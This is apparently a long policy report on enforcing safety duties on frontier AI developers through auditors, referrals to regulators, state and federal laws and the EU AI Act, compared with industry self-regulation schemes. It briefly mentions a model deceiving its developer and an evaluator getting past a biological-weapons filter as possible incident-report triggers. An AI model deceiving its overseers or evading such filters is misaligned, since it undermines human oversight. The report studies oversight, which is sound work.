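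Large developers can afford months of testing more easily than new ones can, so a gate that Anthropic's chief executive supports may also protect Anthropic from new competitors. A threshold based on computing power spares small companies, but it misses dangerous models trained with less computing power. Foreign developers could publish weights where the gate doesn't apply. These objections don't rule out a gate for the strongest hosted models, because few developers make them and their servers are easy to find.

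A public agency with the power to veto releases could misuse it for political ends, as critics suspect happened in June. A private evaluator is less exposed to pressure from the White House, but developers may pay it, and voters can't remove it. American courts also limit how much government power Congress can hand to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the government had reviewed its decision. A private AI evaluator with the final say over releases could expect the same challenge.

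The proposed FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the government. If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the Act doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be released. The evaluator reports only if it sees an emergency, and the Secretary may then do nothing.

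By November, Amodei had expanded his proposal to include embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

It would be better to let the private evaluator start a short hold and have the public authority decide whether to extend it. A severe adverse finding would automatically stop the release for ten days. The hold would then lapse unless the authority had confirmed it and given reasons that the developer could challenge in court. At $40 million a month, a ten-day hold costs about $13 million. If there is a 32% chance that the model is dangerous, a hold that prevents the harm is worthwhile if that harm would exceed roughly $41 million, a much lower threshold than for a month's delay. The evaluator would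 need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes, and the authority would need enough technical staff to decide within ten days. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year.

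## Referring a failure to public authorities

When a developer refuses to repair a fault, a private overseer can pass its evidence to a public authority. Even an informal tip can have a large effect. The Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 came after another company told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. But an overseer can't predict whether officials will listen to a tip or what they will do with it.

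To plan a referral, an overseer first needs permission to report, either in its contract or from a law that overrides the contract. It then has to choose an authority with suitable powers, since an attorney general who can sue over a false statement may be unable to stop a model's release. It also has to present its evidence in a form that the authority can check quickly. The result depends on the authority's legal powers and whether it uses them.

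### Illinois's audit law

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The state senate passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that only California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers.

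The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it from January 2028, and must hire an independent auditor every year from then on.

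The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the developer's internal controls.

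This report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. An attorney general might obtain the full text through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

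The auditor has no duty to tell the state anything. If it concluded that a model might soon cause a disaster, it could write this in its report to the developer and do nothing more.

The audit tests whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements, not whether its models are safe. The developer sets the danger thresholds in its own framework, so a company that promises one weak test for biological weapons, runs it and accurately reports the result could pass the audit with a dangerous model. Another company could fail with a harmless model for skipping a review it had promised. The audit should therefore be quite good at finding broken promises. It might also catch an unsupported safety argument if the developer's claims were materially misleading, but the Act excuses claims made reasonably and in good faith.

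Developers must separately report any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state must also give the public a way to report incidents, which an evaluator could use. But few adverse findings would qualify. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. Deception of the developer counts only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An evaluator that only got past a biological weapons filter would have no incident to report.

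### What a $3 million fine would change

Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the audit and framework rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making a misleading statement and failing to follow the company's own framework. The attorney general could use a bad audit report as evidence of a violation, but the report is not itself a violation.

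For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, or about two days of revenue. The maximum for a first violation is about 18 hours of revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes.

In the earlier deterrence example, finishing the safeguards cost $40 million. Even a developer certain to receive the maximum fine would save money by paying it, unless the attorney general could prove at least 15 violations ($1 million + 14 × $3 million = $43 million). The Act leaves it unclear whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or 30, and a court might have to decide.

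A lawsuit would also harm the developer beyond the fine, because it could expose internal records and alarm customers. Some developers will comply simply because the law requires it. But the Act gives no official the power to hold back or recall a model. From January 2027 a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois. This is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the statement mainly lists owners and contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

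### The other states and Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats these and the Illinois law as versions of one template, with much the same definitions and thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them in detail. Neither California nor New York requires an audit. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

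California's SB 813 already directs a state agency to establish standards and procedures for private auditors. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

The federal proposals would give auditors a much bigger role. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that licensed auditors would assess developers twice a year, and also at the request of the director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Auditors would report to the director and could refer violations to the federal or state attorneys general. They would have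 to refer violations if a catastrophe were imminent.

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a separate bill in July that grew out of this draft. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the strictest rules would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. At least every six months, their licensed auditors would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer could not edit or delay what officials read. It would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge whether they were adequate.

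The bill would also make an auditor risk its licence by keeping quiet about a problem. If a model the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, the department would have to revoke the licence unless the auditor showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. A licensed auditor would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models it assessed, so injured people would mostly have to sue the developer.

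Defying an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary against a model could cost its developer $10 million a day. At that rate, releasing the model a month early would cost $300 million, far more than the $40 million cost of finishing the safeguards. Such orders would become the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also bar states from imposing new auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers, so it would probably displace much of the Illinois law.

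The House sent HB9925 to its committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*), and one sponsor wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The House Science Committee did approve a bill in June that would give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

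| Law or proposal | Latest known status | Who tells the authority about an auditor's finding | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody, as it requires no audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Nobody, as it requires no audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | The developer, in redacted form | $1 million, then $3 million |
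| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study | Not yet decided | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | The auditor | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | The auditor, for the largest developers | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | No auditor has a set duty; expert panel can send alerts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

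### The European Commission's powers

The EU already has much of the authority that Congress is considering. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Companies that build products on a model can also complain that its developer has broken the rules. A private evaluator has no formal right to trigger an alert, but it can send its evidence to the AI Office or the panel's experts.

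The Commission can then demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself. It may appoint independent experts to do this, with access to the model through an API (a connection between programs) or even to its source code. A private evaluator appointed this way would have legal backing for its access request that its own contract can't provide.

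After that, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or ignores an order. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. Even if the developer put the chance of paying it at only one in ten, the expected fine would be $60 million, more than the $40 million cost of finishing the safeguards.

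The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine, restriction or recall under these powers. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the Commission may have sent information requests without announcing them. Developers therefore know the maximum penalty but have little basis for estimating how likely the Commission is to impose it.

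### Auditors who must report illegal acts

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires American financial auditors to report some of their clients' crimes through a staged process.

An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must work out whether one probably occurred, tell management, and make sure the board's audit committee knows. The auditor must report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, management has not dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If it doesn't, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report, even if it resigns. Investors can't sue the auditor over what it writes in that report.

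This procedure has produced few reports, even though its design looks like a good model for AI. It gives the company a chance to report itself, sets very short deadlines, and gives the auditor legal protection. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the SEC received only 29 such reports between the start of 1996 and mid-May 2003, a period that included the Enron and WorldCom frauds. That is about four a year from well over ten thousand public companies.

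The GAO's low count could mean that the threat worked and boards dealt with problems before anyone had to write to the SEC. It could also mean that auditors missed the crimes, or that they avoided reporting clients by never concluding that management's response was inadequate, since the duty depends on that conclusion. The count doesn't show how much each explanation contributed, but an AI scheme can avoid the last problem by tying the duty to events that others can check. The release of a model after it failed the agreed test is a much better trigger than the auditor's opinion that the developer's response is inadequate.

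### Peach Bottom and the nuclear industry's private inspector

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and rate each plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, refers to the companies' shared fear that one more accident anywhere would ruin them all.

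This peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly criticised how the Philadelphia Electric Company ran it, but managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

INPO then became much more effective. In early 1988 its president wrote to the company's leaders that their management had failed and their planned changes were not enough. The company's chairman and president left within months. The NRC did not let the plant restart until 1989. It also fined the company $1.25 million, which was small compared with the cost of keeping a large power station shut for two years.

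INPO could explain in detail what was wrong with a company, and the NRC could make the company act on it. According to Rees, people in the industry called the NRC the "gorilla in the closet". Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply during the 1980s, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO. Private and public inspectors can also miss the same fault, as both did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten most of the way through the reactor lid before workers found it in 2002.

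An AI version of INPO would face a harder task. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without helping a rival. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff. They share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring heavy regulation for everyone, but a company that expects to beat the others may care less about that. And no federal regulator routinely inspects frontier developers as the NRC inspects reactors.

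### Would a duty to report make developers less candid?

Evaluators learn much of what they know about frontier developers through access the developers grant voluntarily. METR had no duty to report, yet it admitted that wanting to be invited back had influenced its decisions. If evaluators sent every adverse finding to a regulator, the developer's lawyers might decide what evaluators saw, and staff might stop writing down their doubts.

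The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how serious this would be. In the original example, the chance of detection (p) was 0.5 and the chance that a sanction would follow (q) was 0.4, so a developer with unfinished safeguards faced a 20% chance of a sanction. Suppose a duty to report raised q to 0.9. Deterrence would then weaken only if secrecy pushed p below about 0.22 (0.2 ÷ 0.9). If p fell to 0.3, the chance of a sanction would still rise to 27%.

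But the evaluator would then find only 30 of every 100 failures instead of 50. If the 20 it no longer found were honest mistakes that the developer would willingly have fixed, the duty would have made its models less safe. The objection is therefore stronger when more of the failures are honest rather than deliberate. Since nobody knows the proportions, the duty should be narrow. An overseer should have to report deliberate deception and imminent danger to life, but be free to handle most other faults with the developer first.

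Aviation offers another way to protect candour. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report safety problems, but many of them distrusted a programme run by the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes the pilots' names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. The programme has since received more than two million reports. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI, because there are only a handful of companies and any detailed description of a model would identify which one built it. But it could still help to have reports collected by a body that does not impose penalties.

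A regulator can also keep the reports it receives confidential. INPO used to give the NRC its analyses of accidents and near misses on the condition that the NRC keep them secret. A consumer group sued for their release, and in 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC. The Illinois law likewise exempts incident reports and unredacted audits from public records requests. Secrecy makes developers more willing to share bad news, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether the regulator acted on it. Publishing a yearly count of referrals and outcomes, without company names, would be a reasonable compromise.

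Compulsory access also answers part of the objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused to give its auditor records could have to pay $1 million a day. But the law can't make an engineer volunteer that something feels wrong, so a good relationship between auditor and developer would still be valuable.

### Confidentiality clauses and whistleblower laws

Contract terms like OpenAI's allow an evaluator to disclose only what the law requires. A law that gave the evaluator a right to warn a regulator, but not a duty, might therefore not help unless it also overrode the contract.

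Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees. The Illinois law forbids developers from silencing or punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when those staff report a violation or a serious danger to officials. It also extends protection under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Neither provision would obviously help an outside evaluation firm whose client cancelled its contract. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act draft has broader protection that covers independent contractors as well as employees. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

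Some older federal laws apply more broadly. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects any individual who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that protection for people who report fraud at public companies extends to employees of those companies' private contractors. This ruling could help a tester whose firm punished her for reporting a publicly traded developer.

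These laws all depend on a suspected violation. They are little help to an evaluator that finds a dangerous model whose developer has broken no law, though a warning may be most needed in that case.

European law offers broader protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors and suppliers, if they learned of the breach through their work. It also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower, and it forbids retaliation such as cancelling a contract early. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting such breaches in November 2025.

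An evaluator should still put its right to report in the contract. One sentence could be enough: "Nothing in this agreement prevents the evaluator from giving a public authority information that it reasonably believes shows a violation of law or a serious danger to the public." A developer might fairly ask for limits, such as a secure channel, and a day's notice unless that would increase the danger or lead to evidence being destroyed.

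### Choosing the recipient and preparing the file

The best recipient depends on the failure. A state attorney general suits a broken safety promise or a misleading public statement. If a listed developer has misled its shareholders, the evaluator should go to the SEC. Unauthorised access to someone else's computers is a matter for the police or the FBI. For a dangerous model that has broken no rule, the AI Office has the clearest powers over models sold in Europe. CAISI has technical staff who can understand the evidence, but it can't order a developer to do anything.

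General laws sometimes allow harsher sanctions than the AI statutes do. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order would be far harsher than a $3 million fine.

The file should open with a page that an official without technical training can follow. That page should identify the model and version, the failure, the harm that could result, the rule the developer may have broken and how soon someone needs to act. The test records should come next, with enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the work. The file should also include the developer's reply and any evidence against the finding. Instructions that would help an attacker should go in a separate annex, sent through a secure channel.

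An overseer that sends the same file to several authorities should tell each of them who else has it, so that they don't wait for each other to act. It should also introduce itself to them well before it has anything to report. An official who has never heard of it will spend the first day checking whether it is genuine, which may be too long in an emergency.

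## Checking whether a scheme punishes anyone: lessons from toothless codes

A private scheme can have clear rules, a ladder of penalties and an appeals procedure without ever penalising anyone. Customers and legislators who rely on the scheme need to find this out before a disaster reveals it. The more useful checks are to compare members with similar companies outside the scheme, or to look at what the overseer had done about a serious harm before it happened. The rulebook doesn't show whether the scheme punishes anyone, and a low count of penalties isn't enough evidence on its own.

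### Promises and fines in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this claim with a game about overusing a shared resource, such as a fishery. In some groups members could make promises, in some they could fine one another, and in some they could do both.

Eight players divided their tokens each round between a safe investment and a common pool. The safe investment paid 5 cents per token, and the pool paid 23 − 0.25X cents per token, where X was the total number of tokens in the pool. Each token added to the pool therefore lowered the pool's return for everybody.

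The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool. Each token then earned 14 cents, 9 cents more than the safe investment, so the group earned an extra $3.24 per round. But any player could earn more by adding tokens, because the other seven bore most of the loss from the lower return. If all eight followed their own interest, each would put in eight tokens. The 64 tokens would then earn 7 cents each, and the group's extra earnings would fall to $1.28, about 40% of the maximum, and to zero if the pool reached 72 tokens.

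*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarised the results of this line of experiments. Players had either 10 or 25 tokens per round, and with 25 they could do much more damage.

| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum gain | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | – |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
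| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another | 25 | 39%, but no improvement after the cost of fining | – |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | – |
| Agree on a joint plan and their own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Decline the chance to agree on a plan and fines | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talking helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce the players' agreements. Players could see the pool's total after each round but not who had cheated, so they scolded the unknown culprit, and a remark about "some scumbucket" was often enough. Talk was less effective with 25 tokens, when players could gain more by cheating.

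Fining was almost useless when players couldn't talk to each other. A player paid 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from someone else. Most fines went to players who had overused the pool, but some fined players took "blind revenge" on cautious players they suspected of fining them.

The 93% result comes from only four groups, so it is limited support for letting an industry write its own penalties. The two groups that declined may have been less cooperative from the start, in which case the fines explain only part of the result. Later experiments also found less benefit from penalties. Arizona State University's summary of a study that Ostrom worked on was headlined *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that informal agreements raised cooperation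 but fines did not.

A voluntary AI code can therefore be useful even without penalties. But the players met face to face, played for small sums, and learned within minutes whether the group had kept its agreement. Frontier developers compete for billions of dollars and can't see one another's safety work, which makes cheating more tempting and harder to notice.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each company's reputation depended on the worst of them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

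The codes set out procedures but not results. Companies had to reduce their waste and releases continually, but a company could arguably have complied by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

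King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production. Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox found no sign with either method that membership helped.

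Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same decade. But after 1990 the rest of the industry began improving faster, while members kept improving at their old pace. The association could have presented the overall fall as a success, and without the comparison with non-members that claim would have been hard to dispute.

Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran studied chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that the code had cut the likelihood of an accident by about two thirds. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which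 gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others. This suggests that companies will follow a code without penalties where it serves their own interests. AI developers might likewise protect their model weights from thieves willingly, but spend much less on preventing misuse that harms strangers.

The association later strengthened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with third-party verification. Members eventually had to have outside auditors certify their management systems too. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta called the turn to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites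 a government report that credits his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

Outside certification closed the most obvious loophole, because a chief executive's signature was no longer enough. But the auditors certify management systems, and a company can have an excellent system for recording its emissions without reducing them. The change should be judged as the original programme was, by whether members then cleaned up faster than non-members.

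### The Press Complaints Commission

British newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991 to handle complaints against them under a code written by a committee of editors. It collapsed in July 2011, after the *Guardian* reported that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked the phone messages of a murdered schoolgirl. The government asked a senior judge, Brian Leveson, to hold a public inquiry, and his report is an unusually detailed account of how a private overseer failed.

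The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) could not compel a newspaper to hand over documents or take sworn evidence, according to the Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and Its Effectiveness*. Newspapers faced no penalty for misleading it. An investigation usually meant an exchange of letters with the newspaper's lawyers or managing editor. The PCC investigated phone hacking this way in 2007 and 2009, and both times appeared to clear the *News of the World*. In 2009 it also criticised the *Guardian*, which had been right about the hacking.

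If the PCC upheld a complaint, it could rebuke the newspaper and make it print the ruling. Its defenders thought this was enough. Christopher Meyer, a former chairman, said editors hated having to admit a mistake in their own pages in words they did not control. Tim Toulmin, a former director, argued that a ruling hurts the editor personally, whereas the company pays a fine. These arguments have some merit, and the editor of the *Financial Times* agreed that prominent corrections were a real deterrent.

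But Leveson found no evidence that even the most severe sanctions had a real impact on offenders. When the PCC condemned the *News of the World* over photographs of Countess Spencer at a private clinic, its owner, Rupert Murdoch, publicly rebuked the editor, Piers Morgan. According to Morgan, Murdoch later apologised, though Murdoch did not recall putting it that way. After Meyer attacked the *Daily Express* for its coverage of the missing child Madeleine McCann, the paper's owner phoned the editor and consoled him for about two hours. Neither editor's career seems to have suffered.

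Newspapers could leave the PCC whenever they liked. Northern & Shell, which owned the *Express*, stopped paying its subscription and left in January 2011. Peta Buscombe, the PCC's chair at the time, told the inquiry that three editors had threatened to leave after rulings against them, though the editors disputed her account. Leveson thought the threat alone could discourage the PCC from criticising newspapers too often, because losing a large publisher would have badly damaged its reputation. In 2009, when Northern & Shell was already wavering, Meyer tried to persuade its owner to stay by writing that a subscription of about £167,000 a year would cost less than the legal fees of staying outside.

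The PCC was also short of money. An industry board set its budget and appointed its chair. The board said it had never refused a request for extra funds, but the PCC's director reported in 2010 that the PCC was "considerably underfunded", with 16 staff and no real increase in five years. The media scholar Roy Greenslade argued that nobody had to interfere in individual cases because the PCC's leaders knew who paid them.

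The PCC mediated many disputes to the complainant's satisfaction, and it quickly stopped photographers from pursuing the McCanns' younger children. Buscombe feared that fines would spoil the relationships that let her staff talk an editor out of a story at one in the morning. An AI evaluator might make a similar argument about its informal contacts with developers. Leveson replied that the press should respect its regulator, and that a regulator should not depend on the consent of the companies it regulates. A more modest reply is that the same body can mediate small disputes and still have proper powers for serious ones.

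The Leveson Inquiry concluded that the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) had lost credibility with the public, politicians and the press itself. The PCC had been through several cycles of scandal and limited reform, and an article in The Political Quarterly describes Leveson's report as another phase of the cycle, because the press still regulated itself afterwards. Most national newspapers joined a new body, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which can impose fines of up to £1 million for serious and systemic failings but fined nobody in its first ten years.

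### SA8000 and the Ali Enterprises fire

SA8000 is a private standard for decent working conditions, covering child labour, pay, and health and safety. On 20 August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. The factory caught fire 22 days later, and more than 250 workers died.

A Pakistani federal inquiry found no fire alarms, two permanently locked exits on the second floor and a wooden mezzanine that the owners had built illegally, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. Grids on the windows stopped people from climbing out. A court later convicted two men of starting the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money, but arson does not explain why so many workers were trapped.

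Four organisations had a part in the certificate. Social Accountability International (SAI), which wrote and owned the SA8000 standard, never inspected the factory. Its sister organisation SAAS accredited certifiers, including RINA. RINA subcontracted the inspection to a Pakistani company, RI&CA, which SAAS had not accredited and which approved an unusually high share of factories. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that two inspectors had visited.

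RINA (2018) maintained that the factory complied when it was audited and had apparently stopped by the time of the fire. Conditions would have had to decline remarkably between the visits in June and July and the fire in September. Workers gave a simpler explanation. One told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came, and survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss them if they told auditors the truth. The campaign supports the victims in their dispute with RINA, so its account is partisan, but the federal inquiry's findings about the building are hard to reconcile with a certificate for safe working conditions.

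The scheme could not have withdrawn the certificate in time because its auditors had reported nothing wrong. After the fire, RINA suspended its SA8000 work in Pakistan, and SAAS banned subcontracted audits there. SAI and SAAS called RINA "solely responsible" for the decisions at the factory, while RINA blamed the government for not following up its own inspections. In 2018 eight campaign groups filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian government (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018). Months of mediation produced an agreement that would have paid the families and made RINA improve its audits, but RINA refused to sign it, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

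The German discount chain KiK did have the power to make the factory safe. It reportedly bought about 90% of the factory's output, so the owners could hardly have ignored a demand from KiK to unlock the doors.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international trade union federations. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

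The factories did not choose or pay the inspectors. The clothing companies funded the scheme in proportion to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. A chief safety inspector, whom no single company could dismiss, ran the inspections and published each factory's results with a repair plan and deadlines. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the governing committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair.

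A factory that missed its deadlines received a notice, then a warning. If it still refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it. In the five years to 2018, the signatories cut off roughly 100 factories, about 6% of the total. The scheme also made compliance easier by requiring each clothing company to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs. By 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, and two years later they had fixed more than 90%.

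The unions could enforce the companies' obligations. Disputes went first to the committee and then to binding arbitration, and courts in the companies' home countries could enforce the award. In 2016 the unions took two large clothing companies to arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of not making their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both companies settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair more than 150 factories. The companies' names were kept secret under the settlements, which made them less of a deterrent to other companies.

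A rival scheme's record makes it doubtful that the arbitration clause explains the Accord's success. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies refused to join the Accord and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to take them to arbitration. The Alliance suspended more than 170 factories and reported that its suppliers had made about 93% of the required repairs by the end of 2018. Both schemes inspected factories, published their findings and took away orders, so these features probably account for most of the improvement in the factories. Arbitration mattered for keeping the clothing companies committed, since they might otherwise have lost interest once press coverage faded. The Alliance may also have performed better because people kept comparing it with the Accord.

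Conditions in Bangladesh were also unusually favourable. The factories depended on exports, and the signatories bought enough of their output that exclusion would hurt them badly. More than a thousand deaths had made it embarrassing for a well-known brand to stay out. And the inspectors were looking for cracked columns and locked doors, which competent engineers mostly agree about. Even so, the inspections did not cover every danger. In 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory covered by the Accord and killed 13 people, and boilers were then outside the inspectors' remit. The scheme also needed the government to tolerate it. After objections from factory owners and a long court case, a Bangladeshi body on which the owners had seats took over the inspections in 2020.

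### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

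The commitments closely resemble the original Responsible Care codes. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can leave without penalty. No body is responsible for recording broken promises, let alone punishing them, so volunteers and non-profit groups have recorded them instead.

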